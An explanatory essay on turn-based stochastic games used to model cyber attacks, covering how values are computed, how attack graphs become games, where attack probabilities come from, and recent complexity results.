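# Attacker and defender as players in a stochastic game: what full-observation models of cyber security assume

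## States, turns and chance: the game explained

A turn-based stochastic security game is a mathematical model of a break-in to a computer system. An attacker and a defender take turns to act, and chance decides whether each action works. The attacker wins if play ever reaches a state that represents a successful attack, such as the intruder copying a customer database. Analysts use these models to calculate the probability that an attack succeeds when both sides play as well as they can. The standard version assumes full observation, meaning that both players see the current state of the system and every earlier move. Real intruders try to stay hidden, so the usefulness of the calculated probability depends a good deal on how much this assumption distorts it.

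*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the general form of these games. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (Raghavan) describes Shapley's version, in which two players face a table of payoffs and simultaneously choose, one a row and the other a column. One player pays the other the amount in the chosen cell, and the pair of choices also sets the odds of which table they face next. Every round has some positive probability of ending the game.

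Security models mostly need a simpler game, which Anne Condon's *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992) describes. A token sits on a diagram of points and arrows. At some points player 1 chooses where the token goes next, at others player 0 chooses, and at the rest the token moves to a neighbour at random. Two points are dead ends. Player 1 wins if the token arrives at one particular dead end, and player 0 wins otherwise. Such games are called "reachability" games because one player tries to get the token to a target and the other tries to prevent it, with no rewards along the way. Condon was not the first to study games in which players take turns. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* dates the earliest studies of turn-based games to the 1980s and 90s.

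### The pieces

Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker define a stochastic game for security in *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios*. The game has a finite set of states S, where a state describes the whole situation at one moment. Every state is exactly one of four types, which are attacker, defender, chance and final. Play begins in a start state s₀. In an attacker state s, the attacker picks an action a, and a transition function T gives the next state, T(s, a). Defender states work the same way, with the defender choosing. In a chance state s, neither player chooses, and the game moves to each possible next state s′ with probability P(s, s′), where these probabilities add up to 1. Final states end the game, and a label marks the ones that count as success for the attacker.

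Here is a small intrusion in that form, with invented numbers. The attacker starts outside a company's network and wants its customer database.

| State | Who decides | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | attacker | send staff a malicious e-mail, or attack the public web server |
| E-mail sent | chance | 0.5: attacker controls a laptop; 0.5: attack over |
| Server under attack | chance | 0.12: theft; 0.88: attack over |
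| Laptop in attacker's hands | defender | reinstall the laptop, or cut off the database |
| Reinstallation | chance | 0.8: attacker is back outside; 0.2: theft |
| Cut-off | chance | 0.5: attack over; 0.5: theft |
| Theft | final | the attacker has won |
| Attack over | final | the defender has won |

*PRISM-games* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, 2017), which describes a software tool for solving such games, uses no chance states. It attaches the probabilities to the actions instead, so that choosing action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability δ(s, a)(s′). The difference isn't substantive, because a chance state just represents the random step after an action as a separate state.

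The probabilities are inputs to the game, and solving it does not test whether they are accurate. Aslanyan and colleagues assume that each action succeeds or fails independently of the others, and they do not try to find realistic figures, calling that task "a research topic in itself".

### Strategies and the value

A strategy is a rule for what a player does in each situation the player can distinguish. Formally, it is a function from histories to actions, or to probability distributions over actions if the player may randomise. A history is the sequence of states so far, ending in one of that player's own states. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. For example, "Whenever the attacker holds a laptop, reinstall it" is memoryless, but "Reinstall the first time, cut off the database the second time" requires memory because the defender has to count.

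Once both players have settled on a strategy, only chance is left, and the probability of a successful attack is a matter of arithmetic. The hard part is that each player's best strategy depends on the other's. Suppose the attacker commits to a strategy σ and the defender answers with whichever strategy τ hurts most. The best the attacker can secure this way is

sup over σ of inf over τ of Pr(attack succeeds),

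where "sup" and "inf" are, roughly, the largest and smallest achievable values. If the defender commits first instead, the order flips to inf over τ of sup over σ. Committing first can't help, so the first quantity is never larger than the second. In turn-based stochastic games they are equal, a classical theorem that Gimbert and Horn (2009), in *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices*, restate, and the common number is the value of the game. The theorem also gives each player an optimal strategy that is memoryless and involves no randomising. A defender could publish its whole response plan and lose nothing by it.

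That last consequence, which sounds odd to people who have worked in security, depends heavily on full observation. Both players see the state, and the probabilities of future events depend on the state alone, so the history adds no useful information and neither player gains by being unpredictable. A defender who could not see the state would value the history as evidence of where the attacker might be. Even with full observation, deadlines are an exception. If the question is whether the attack succeeds within ten steps, the best move can depend on how many steps remain, and the tool from Kwiatkowska and colleagues produces strategies with memory for such cases.

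All this treats the game as zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. This holds automatically when the model counts only success probabilities, since an attack that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p, but no longer automatically once other losses matter. Galinkin (2021) points out in the survey *Information Security Games* that both sides can lose more in an attack than either could recover. A game that counts only the probability of theft also doesn't penalise a defender who unplugs the database for good. Modellers who care about such losses have to add them explicitly.

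### Solving for the value

The value of every state follows from the values of the states one step ahead. Write v(s) for the probability of a successful attack from state s under best play by both sides. Then:

- in a final state, v(s) = 1 if the attack has succeeded and 0 if it has not;
- in an attacker state, v(s) = the maximum over actions a of v(T(s, a));
- in a defender state, v(s) = the minimum over actions a of v(T(s, a));
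- in a chance state, v(s) = the sum over next states s′ of P(s, s′) · v(s′).

For the database example, let x be the value when the attacker is outside and y the value when the attacker holds a laptop. After the chance states drop out, two equations remain:

y = min(0.8x + 0.2, 0.5)
x = max(0.5y, 0.12)

The solution is x = 1/6 and y = 1/3. The attacker should send the e-mail, the defender should reinstall the laptop, and the theft succeeds about one time in six.

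Two equations are easy to solve by hand, but for thousands of states the usual method is value iteration. It starts with a guess of 1 for the success states and 0 for everything else, then repeatedly recomputes every state from its successors using the rules above. Values spread backwards from the success states, and the best action can change as they do. If each sweep covers one full round of the example, the estimate of x goes 0.12, 0.148, 0.159, 0.164, 0.165, approaching 1/6. The first figure comes from the web server, because with a single round to play the e-mail route is worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. From the second sweep on, the e-mail route is better, because a reinstallation only sends the attacker back outside, and being outside now has a value above zero.

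The estimates converge, but *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) notes that no practical bound exists on how far any one of them is from the true value, which makes it hard to know when to stop the computation. The paper's solution is to keep an upper estimate as well as the lower one and stop when the two are close. In the example, the upper estimate starts at 1 and falls to 0.25, 0.2, 0.18, 0.172 and then 0.169, so after five sweeps the value must lie between 0.165 and 0.169.

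Loops can give the equations more than one solution. Suppose an attacker can either strike, with a 0.12 chance of success, or wait and stay in the same state. The equation is x = max(x, 0.12), which is satisfied by 0.12 but also by 0.5 and 1. The true value is 0.12, because an attacker who waits for ever never steals anything. Iteration from below finds this value, but an upper estimate that starts at 1 stays there unless the algorithm detects the loop and corrects for it. Gimbert and Horn point out that Condon's method, which guesses the values and checks them against the equations, is correct only for games that are certain to end however the players behave. Shapley avoided the problem by giving every round a chance of ending the game. Raghavan explains that the equations then have a single solution and the iteration converges to it.

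### Seeing, knowing and taking turns

"Full observation" is easy to mix up with two other assumptions that often travel with it.

Game theorists call full observation "perfect information", which concerns what the players see. In Galinkin's security example, a defender with perfect information knows which machines on the network the intruder has infected and which internet addresses the attack comes from. If an intruder goes unnoticed on a laptop for a month, the defender lacks perfect information, however well it understands intruders in general.

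Players have complete information when they know which actions exist, how likely each is to work and what each side wants. A hospital has perfect but incomplete information if its monitoring catches every step an intruder makes but its staff can't tell whether the intruder means to sell the patient records or encrypt them for ransom. Poker, as Galinkin observes, is a game of complete but imperfect information, since everyone knows what winning means but nobody sees the other hands.

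Galinkin classes stochastic games as games of imperfect information, on the grounds that nobody can be sure what effect an action will have. This conflates uncertainty about what will happen with uncertainty about what has happened. Backgammon is a game of perfect information because both players see each roll of the dice, even though neither can predict it. Similarly, a defender who orders a reinstallation without knowing whether it will work still has perfect information if they then learn the result. They have imperfect information if they never find out whether the intruder has gone.

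The timing of the players' choices also matters. Suppose a company has two servers and can inspect one of them tonight, while an intruder can enter one of them tonight and succeeds if the inspector is at the other. If both choose at the same moment, each does best to toss a coin, and the intruder succeeds half the time. If they take turns, whoever moves second sees the other's choice and always wins. Shapley's players choose at the same moment. They see the table in front of them and remember every past round, but neither knows what the other is choosing now. Raghavan therefore reserves the term "perfect information" for stochastic games in which at most one player has a real choice in any state, which is the turn-based case.

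Modelling simultaneous decisions as alternating ones favours whoever moves second. Aslanyan and colleagues make this choice deliberately. Within each stage of an attack, their defender commits first, and the attacker sees which defences are under way before acting. This errs on the safe side if the aim is to show that an attack is unlikely.

### Attack graphs and attack-defence trees

Analysts usually derive a large security game from a diagram of the attack instead of writing it out state by state.

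An attack graph shows how an attacker can use existing capabilities and vulnerabilities to gain further capabilities. A capability is something the attacker can do or reach, and at any moment the attacker either has it or doesn't. A simple graph might have three nodes, *can reach the web server* → *can run programs on the web server* → *can read the database*. The first arrow exists because the server's software has a flaw, and the second because someone left the database password in a file on the server. Patching the flaw removes the first arrow. In its basic form, the graph does not include the defender.

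An attack-defence tree reads downwards from the attacker's goal and includes the defender's countermeasures. A three-node example, simplified from one by Aslanyan and colleagues, has the goal *virus file stays on the computer* at the top. Below it are two leaves, the attacker's action *send an e-mail with the virus attached* and the defender's action *run anti-virus software*. The attacker achieves the goal if the e-mail works and the anti-virus fails. Aslanyan and colleagues give the e-mail a 0.2 probability of success and the anti-virus 0.7, so the attacker's probability of success is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

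Their full tree adds a second way in, a USB stick that works with probability 0.6, and a later stage in which the attacker must execute the file (0.75) while the defender tries to restore the system's registry to an earlier state (0.85). An ordinary tree doesn't specify the order of events, so they add connectors that do, which divide the tree into stages. Each stage becomes a small game that starts where the previous one ended. The defender picks a set of defences, the attacker picks a set of actions, and a chance state determines whether the stage succeeds.

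For one pair of strategies, with the attacker using only the e-mail, they calculate a success probability of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.00675. The attacker could do better, so this is not the value of the game. Trying both the e-mail and the USB stick gets the virus in with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68, which raises the overall success probability to about 0.023. Neither player has a reason to hold back, because actions have no cost in this calculation.

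The defender in that pair runs the anti-virus only if the virus has arrived, and restores the registry only if the virus has also survived the scan. These rules are sensible for a defender who knows both facts, so the notation already assumes full observation before anyone has argued for it.

### Asking the game a question

Tools such as PRISM-games take their questions in a formal language called rPATL, short for "probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards". It looks forbidding and is mostly abbreviation. Take the question a defender would naturally ask: what is the highest probability of blocking the attack that the defender can guarantee? In rPATL it is

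⟨⟨D⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ G ¬success ]

The double angle brackets name the player who chooses a strategy, here the defender D, and all other players may act in whatever way is worst for D. Pmax=? denotes the highest probability that D can guarantee. G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the part in square brackets describes a play that never enters a success state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a query of the same shape to find the highest probability of avoiding hazards that a robot can guarantee while other robots move around it.

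For the database example, the answer is 5/6. The attacker's version, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ F success ], where F means "eventually", returns 1/6. The two probabilities add up to 1 because the game has a value.

Replacing the question mark with a threshold gives a yes-or-no question. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥0.03 [ F success ] is true if the attacker has a strategy that succeeds with probability at least 0.03 whatever the defender does. In the virus example it is false, because the attacker's highest achievable probability is about 0.023. Writing F≤10 in place of F adds a deadline of ten steps. The operator R handles expected costs, so an analyst can ask whether some attack succeeds with probability at least 0.005 at an expected cost of no more than 500. Besides the answer, the tool can return a strategy that achieves it.

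In these queries, a "guarantee" is a minimum. The defender can secure a 5/6 chance of holding against the most damaging attacker in the model, and a clumsier attacker who goes for the web server fails 88 times in 100. The 5/6 is therefore not a forecast of how often the defence will hold. It also applies only to attackers whose options are in the table, so it does not cover an intruder with a third way in.

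## From an attack graph to a game, and the assumptions made on the way

Writing out a game by hand, as with the laptop and the customer database, is practical for eight states but impractical for a company network. Khakpour and Parker (2022) automate most of the work in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*. Their software turns a network scan into an attack graph, turns the graph into a turn-based stochastic game, and passes the game to PRISM-games for solving. Their shorter conference version from 2024, *Partially-Observable Security Games for Attack-Defence Analysis in Software Systems*, explains the same construction more plainly. They are mainly interested in attacks that the defender can only partly see, but they start with a game in which both sides see everything. The version with hidden moves keeps most of that game's parts and assumptions.

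### Scan, graph, game

A network scan lists the machines, the services they run and the known flaws in those services. The software writes each finding as a logical fact, for example that a certain file server has the flaw listed as CVE-2018-1000028 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Attack steps are rules that combine facts. Under one rule, roughly, an attacker can write to the server's files if the attacker can run programs on some machine, that machine can reach the server, the server shares a folder with it under a particular setting, and the server has the flaw. MulVAL, an existing program for reasoning about vulnerabilities across a network, applies such rules to the facts and produces the attack graph, a record of the chains of steps that lead to a chosen goal.

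The example that Khakpour and Parker work through has the goal of taking down a server named plycent03. It contains four attack steps.

| Attack step | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | an open network route to plycent03 | access to a service on plycent03 |
| Memory tampering | a network route to plycent02 and a flaw there | root access (full control) on plycent02 |
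| Indirect access | root access on plycent02 and a connection from there to plycent03 | access to the same service on plycent03 |
| Denial of service | access to that service and a flaw in plycent03 | plycent03 goes down |

An attacker who finds the direct route blocked can still go through plycent02.

Khakpour and Parker turn this into a game by giving every capability a variable that is either true or false. The facts from the scan start as true, and everything the attacker would have to gain starts as false. An attack step is available when all its requirements are true and its result is still false. If the attacker takes the step, the result becomes true with probability p; otherwise nothing changes. For the denial-of-service step, p is 0.74, so an attacker who has reached the vulnerable service brings the server down in about three out of four attempts.

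Defender actions turn variables from true to false. If the attacker has root access on plycent02 through the memory-tampering flaw, the defender can patch the flaw. The patch works with probability 0.85. The variables for the attacker's root access and the flaw's existence then both become false, so the attacker can't use the flaw to get back in. If the patch fails, both stay true. This defence reacts to something the attacker has gained, but the model also allows preventive defences, such as patching a machine that nobody has attacked yet.

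One more variable records whose turn it is, and a scheduler updates it after each move. The players need not alternate strictly. In the case study, the defender gets a turn only after certain types of attacker action, such as a suspicious login, and the choice of types greatly affects the defender's chances.

A state of the game is one complete setting of all these variables. With n variables there are up to 2ⁿ settings, so the game grows much faster than the graph. The case study's graph has 50 nodes and 18 attack steps, and even its smallest game has about 17,600 states. In tests based on a real network of sixteen machines, PRISM-games took up to about two minutes for games of around 1.4 million states, and some larger combinations of attacks and defences were too big to handle.

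### Five assumptions

Khakpour and Parker state five assumptions about how the players behave. The first is that there is one attacker and one defender, with attackers who work together counting as one. If one criminal has a stolen password and a partner has the exploit, the model treats them as a single player who has both. This keeps the game to two sides with opposite aims, and such a game has a value. With several independent attackers, there may be no single value to calculate, because the outcome can depend on who helps whom. Tracking attackers separately would also make the state space much larger. Ten capabilities allow about a thousand combinations for one attacker, but three attackers need thirty variables, which allow about a billion.

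The attacker wants as many capabilities as possible, and the defender tries to prevent new ones and revoke old ones but never attacks the attacker. Because these aims conflict, the solver can use the same maximum and minimum rules as in the laptop example. However, the solver maximises the probability of the target specified in the query, such as the failure of plycent03, rather than the number of capabilities. The difference usually doesn't matter, since an extra capability never blocks a step towards the target, but it does matter when gaining a capability alerts the defender. An intruder who wants one particular database may avoid a well-monitored server that an intruder collecting capabilities would take.

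Khakpour and Parker also look for the lowest total of defence costs and damage that the defender can guarantee while blocking the attack. Here too, they assume that the attacker opposes the defender, doing whatever costs the defender most even if a real attacker would gain nothing from it.

Under the persistence assumption, an attacker keeps a capability, such as root access on a host, until the defender revokes it. The variables then change only when a player acts, so the game needs no clock, and the past matters only through the current state. Revocation also creates loops in the game, because the attacker can lose a capability and regain it. The equations for the values then depend on each other in a circle, as they did for the laptop. Without revocation, the attacker's set of capabilities could only grow, and an attack that required ten new capabilities would end after ten successful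 steps.

Khakpour and Parker also assume that the attacker only tries steps that can gain something new, so a step is available only while its result is false. This keeps the game smaller. A failed step stays available, so an attacker who gets to move again can repeat it. With unlimited tries and no interference, even a step with a 0.1 chance of success eventually works.

Less obviously, the restriction also stops an attacker from preparing a backup route to access they already have. In the example graph, direct and indirect access to plycent03 set the same variable. An attacker who has gained direct access can't then complete the indirect route as a backup, because the variable is already true. If the defender later revokes the access, the attacker has to take one of the routes again.

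The last assumption is that the defender immediately sees the consequences of every observable attack. Khakpour and Parker rely on intrusion detection systems for this, but they concede that such systems report only some attacks. In the fully observed game, every attack is observable, so the defender can choose a separate action for each actual state, which justifies taking the minimum state by state. A defender who couldn't tell two states apart would have to choose the same action in both, and the simple recursion would overestimate how well the defender could do.

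Not everyone who models attacks as turn-based games accepts this. In *Formalizing Real-world Threat Scenarios*, Tavolato, Luh and Eresheim describe a similar game, also intended for PRISM-games, in which the defender doesn't know at first that an attack has begun. Until some action detects it, the defender can take only general precautions. Their attacker is weaker too, with a limited budget, a skill level that rules out some actions, and a stock of "initiative" that generally runs down over the game. When it reaches zero, the attacker gives up. Khakpour and Parker's attacker has no such limit and can keep trying as long as some step remains available.

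### A running example

Two of the paper's probabilities are enough to build a much smaller game, which does not appear in the paper. In this game, the effect of changing an assumption is easy to calculate.

The attacker has just gained access to a machine, and it is the defender's turn. The defender tries to remove the attacker. Removal succeeds with probability 0.85 and ends the attack. If it fails, the attacker tries the final step, which succeeds with probability 0.74. If the final step fails, the defender moves again and the sequence repeats.

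Let v be the probability that the attack succeeds, measured at the moment when the defender is about to move. The attacker survives the removal attempt with probability 0.15. After that, the attacker either wins at once, with probability 0.74, or is back where the round began, with probability 0.26. So

v = 0.15 × (0.74 + 0.26v)
v = 0.111 + 0.039v
v = 0.111 / 0.961 ≈ 0.116.

The attack succeeds with probability 0.116, and the defender successfully defends with probability 0.884. The first round contributes 0.111 of the 0.116, so it makes little difference whether this attacker persists forever or gives up after one failed attempt.

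Neither player has a real decision to make here. The defender could wait instead of removing the attacker, but the attacker would then succeed with probability 0.770, so waiting is never sensible. The result when both sides make the obvious choice, 0.116, is therefore also the value of the game.

The example omits much of the original graph. In that graph, the 0.85 belongs to a patch on plycent02 and the 0.74 to an attack on plycent03, with another step in between. The attacker also has a direct route to plycent03, which a patch on plycent02 wouldn't close, so successful removal would not end the attack. The example also begins after the attacker has got in, so 0.116 is the probability that such an intrusion succeeds, not the probability that a company suffers a successful attack this year.

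The equation also assumes that each attempt's chance of success is independent of earlier attempts, which is doubtful for both players. If removal failed because the defender overlooked a second account that the attacker had created, repeating the same procedure will fail again. If removal either works the first time or never works, while the attacker's attempts remain independent, an attacker who survives the first removal has unlimited tries and is certain to succeed, and v rises to 0.15. If instead the attacker's final step either works the first time or never works, perhaps because the exploit doesn't fit the installed version of the software, only the first try counts, and v falls to 0.111.

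Errors in the two probabilities themselves can do more damage. With removal probability r and final-step probability s, the value is

v = (1 − r)s / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − s)).

| | Final step 0.50 | Final step 0.74 | Final step 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal 0.70 | 0.176 | 0.241 | 0.278 |
| Removal 0.85 | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.137 |
| Removal 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.045 |

A fairly large change in the attacker's skill moves the value from 0.081 to 0.137, as the middle row shows. A seemingly modest drop in the defender's reliability, from 0.95 to 0.70, multiplies the value by more than six in the middle column. The value depends mostly on how often removal fails, and Khakpour and Parker assume that a domain expert supplies that kind of number.

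### Where the attack probabilities come from

For steps that exploit a known flaw, Khakpour and Parker start from the flaw's exploitability score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. In the case study, the scores run from 0 to 4. A flaw in the download tool curl gets 3.9, and a flaw in the Linux kernel gets 1.8. Steps that exploit no flaw, such as ordinary use of a service, get 0.8, based on expert judgement.

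Dividing the scores by 4 would turn curl's 3.9 into 0.98 and give 0.45 for the kernel. These look like probabilities, but nobody arrived at them by counting how often attempts succeed. A flaw scores high because an attacker can reach it from the internet without an account. The score doesn't measure whether a particular exploit works on a particular server, which can depend on the server's configuration and any protection in front of it. It seems reasonable to expect that attackers succeed more often with easier flaws, so the scores may well put the steps in roughly the right order. However, the game multiplies the numbers together, so their values need to be accurate as well as their order.

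FIRST warns against reading too much into the scores. Its *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* has a section headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk", and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the base scores as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity". A flaw therefore has the same base score on every network, whereas an attack graph is meant to capture how networks differ. *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, uses the standard definition of risk as likelihood times impact, and the exploitability score is at best a hint about the likelihood.

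The game may also use the wrong scores. MulVAL uses the base score of each step to compute a cumulative score, the probability that an attacker who starts at an entry point ever reaches and completes that step. The game should instead use the probability that a step works once its requirements are in place, because the earlier steps are already moves in the game. For example, if two successive steps each work with probability 0.8, the attacker completes both with probability 0.64, which is also the cumulative score of the later step. A game that used cumulative scores would multiply 0.8 by 0.64 and get 0.51, counting the earlier step twice. Khakpour and Parker define p correctly, as the probability of applying a step successfully, but they name the cumulative score as their source for it. If the game does use that score, it understates the attacker's chances, and more so on longer routes.

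### Why EPSS doesn't fill the gap

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). According to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an EPSS score estimates the probability of observing any attempt to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* explains that a statistical model, trained on the features of past flaws and records of their exploitation, produces new scores every day for every published CVE. Unlike a CVSS score, an EPSS score can turn out to be wrong. If attackers try to exploit far more than a tenth of the flaws scored 0.1 within 30 days, the model is badly calibrated.

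It would still be a mistake to replace the 0.74 with an EPSS score. The game requires the probability that an attempt succeeds, whereas EPSS estimates whether anyone will try, which in the game is the attacker's decision. An obscure flaw in industrial software might have an EPSS score near zero because hardly anyone tries to exploit it, yet work every time for the one group that does. Conversely, automated scanners may try a well-known old flaw across much of the internet every day and nearly always fail, because most owners patched it years ago.

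EPSS also covers exploitation attempts against any network, while the defender cares about only one. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits*, a security vendor's summary of a 2024 study by the Cyentia Institute and FIRST, reports that attackers try fewer than 5% of exploited flaws against more than one in ten organisations. Most exploited flaws are therefore never tried against most organisations.

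EPSS could be more useful one stage earlier, for estimating how likely an attack is to begin. An analyst might combine that estimate with the value of the game to get something closer to a forecast. The probabilities inside the game would have to come from other sources, such as penetration tests or records of past incidents.

### Flaws that are not in the graph

A scan can only report flaws that someone has already found and published. A zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it, is not in the catalogue, so MulVAL receives no fact about it and the graph leaves out any step that uses it.

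Unknown flaws can only raise the attacker's true chances above the calculated ones, because a longer list of actions can't lower the attacker's maximum. The size of the increase depends on where the flaw is. If the attacker in the running example also has an unpublished exploit that makes the final step work with probability 0.95, v rises from 0.116 to 0.144. No exploit for the final step can raise v above 0.15, because the attacker must first survive a removal attempt. A flaw that lets the attacker skip the defender's turn is much worse. For example, an unlisted way to carry out the 0.74 step before the defender acts raises the probability of success to at least 0.74. Even these figures are generous to the defender, who in reality doesn't know the flaw exists and can't plan for it.

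The record for 2026 suggests how much the scans had been missing. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE records by 13 November. Another count, by CVE.ICU, was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Many of these flaws are old. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites researchers at Cisco Talos who attribute the surge to AI working through old code. Those flaws were already there when earlier scans missed them, so an attack graph from 2025 would have left them out.

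Attackers use only a small share of the flaws in the catalogue. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's estimate has held steady at about 1.4%. For flaws that AI discovered, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a figure of about 1%, also from VulnCheck. Microsoft's October release listed 1,415 flaws, and Hinton notes that attackers had exploited one of them. So a graph that includes every published flaw contains many steps that real attackers are unlikely to take, but the solver will still use those steps if they help the attacker.

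The counts of CVE records and of exploited flaws are both rough. Some CVE records describe no real vulnerability, so they can add attack steps that don't work. jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (2026) points to the Linux kernel team, which assigns CVE numbers freely on the grounds that "any bug could be a security bug". Counts of exploited flaws vary with the definition. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysts found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, while Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, shows 674 new listings of exploited flaws over eight months. A listing can concern a flaw from an earlier year, which probably explains part of the gap. The scoreboard also warns against dividing its listings by the number of CVE records, which has grown partly because more organisations are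 now allowed to issue them. Some of the same caution applies to VulnCheck's 1.4%.

Official lists of exploited vulnerabilities can omit flaws that attackers are already using. In November 2026, VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, a free medical records system, to attract attackers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers on 8 November. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of which appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. If a clinic had scanned its network on 7 November and built its game from the results, the game would have lacked those five attack steps when attackers began using them.

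Khakpour and Parker acknowledge both weaknesses. They write that reasonable results depend on accurate parameters, including attack probabilities, and that their approach protects only against known attacks, not zero-days. Their answer is to build the game into a monitor that runs alongside the network, uses attackers' observed behavior to correct the probabilities, and eventually extracts new attack scenarios from it. This would deal with the out-of-date scan if the monitor rebuilds the graph often enough.

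It would improve the probability estimates less, because most organisations see few serious intrusions. After ten observed attempts at a step whose true success rate is 0.74, the estimate could easily be off by a quarter in either direction. The monitor also records only the attempts it detects. If successful intrusions tend to be harder to detect than failed ones, failures will make up too large a share of its records, and the estimates will understate the attacker's capability.

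## The case for assuming that both sides see everything

Analysts who use these games know that real defenders don't see every move an intruder makes. They assume full observation because much useful mathematics depends on it and because they think they know which way it biases the results. The first reason holds up well, but the second justifies only the assumption that the attacker sees everything, not the assumption that the defender does.

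### A plan that fits in a table

With full observation, the defender has a best plan that assigns one fixed action to each state. If a company's security team can face 200 different situations, the plan is a table with 200 rows. Whoever is on shift looks up the current situation and takes the listed action, without reading the previous shift's notes or drawing random numbers. If the team can't see the state, the best action may depend on the whole record of alerts so far. When each turn brings either an alert or silence, there are about a million possible records after twenty turns.

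Following the table also requires less information than the phrase "both sides see everything" suggests. The team has to know the current state when its turn comes, but it doesn't need to have watched the intrusion unfold. Investigators who arrive late can still pick the right row once they work out which machines the intruder currently controls.

The plan's guarantee holds whatever the attacker does. In a typical example from Aslanyan and colleagues, the defender can keep the probability of a successful attack at or below 0.001. This applies even if the attacker acts at random, has a copy of the table, or makes mistakes, so the analyst needs no theory of how attackers think. That helps a lot when nobody knows who the attacker will be. Such a theory is harder to avoid when the two sides' interests only partly conflict, because the best defence against a calculating attacker may do badly against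 an erratic one.

However, the guarantee holds only if the defender can find the right row. A team that mistakes "intruder on the laptop" for "nothing happening" will take the wrong action, and the 0.001 no longer applies.

### How hard the games are to solve

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Condon showed in 1992 that simple stochastic games come close to this. She proved that the question of whether player 1 can win with probability greater than 1/2 is in both NP and coNP, which means that the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", always has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

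In a security game, the proof of a "yes" is a strategy for the attacker. Once that strategy is fixed, only the defender has choices left, and the resulting one-player problem can be solved by linear programming in polynomial time. The proof of a "no" is a strategy for the defender, which can be checked in the same way. Both proofs rely on the best strategies being memoryless, because a strategy that depended on the whole history might be too long to write down.

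The same check lets an auditor who distrusts the solver confirm its answer without solving the game. In the database example, the solution was to reinstall the laptop every time, which limits the attacker's probability of success to 1/6. The auditor can fix that rule and calculate this probability for each of the attacker's two options. Attacking the web server succeeds with probability 0.12. Sending the e-mail succeeds with probability x = 0.5 × (0.8x + 0.2), so x = 1/6. Neither option exceeds 1/6, so the guarantee holds.

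For more than thirty years, nobody knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm could find the strategies. *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, 2024) translated the games into semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming, but the complexity of that problem was also unsettled.

Progress was much faster in autumn 2026. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes an OpenAI preprint of 5 October with an algorithm for turn-based stochastic games in general. According to the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal OpenAI model produced the work. The algorithm's running time is quasipolynomial, which lies between polynomial and exponential. For an input of length n = 1,000, the polynomial n³ is 10⁹, a typical quasipolynomial formula gives about 10³⁰,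 and the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. Also in October, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reached quasipolynomial time by a different method.

A polynomial-time algorithm followed in November. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) lists it among the month's major results and describes it as finding the optimal strategy of a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information.

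Two of the other papers show how such an algorithm can work. The equations for the values have the form v = f(v), where f takes maxima, minima and averages. None of these operations can magnify a change, so if no entry of v moves by more than 0.1, no entry of f(v) does either. Soleymani and Farina note that a polynomial-time method for solving equations of roughly this kind would settle the complexity of simple stochastic games. Lu and colleagues prove a lemma that provides such a method, adapting a construction from another OpenAI preprint, dated 24 November. Together, the two statements imply a polynomial-time algorithm for every simple stochastic game, although Lu and colleagues use the lemma for something else and don't draw this conclusion.

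Lu and colleagues aim to prove a theorem about games with few chance states. For a fixed number k of chance states, the number of steps is polynomial and doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have. But the polynomial's degree grows like 2ᵏ, so the theorem is poorly suited to security games, where almost any action can fail and therefore leads to a chance state. Even in the database example, four of the eight states are chance states.

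Analysts had mostly managed without a polynomial-time algorithm because value iteration is fast enough on many games. But it is slow when progress per turn is tiny. Suppose that in each hour an intruder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the theft, and the defender has the same chance of catching the intruder. The theft succeeds with probability 0.5, but value iteration gives only 0.09 after 1,000 sweeps and 0.43 after 10,000. Soleymani and Farina point out that the standard bound on the number of steps can be exponential in the size of the input.

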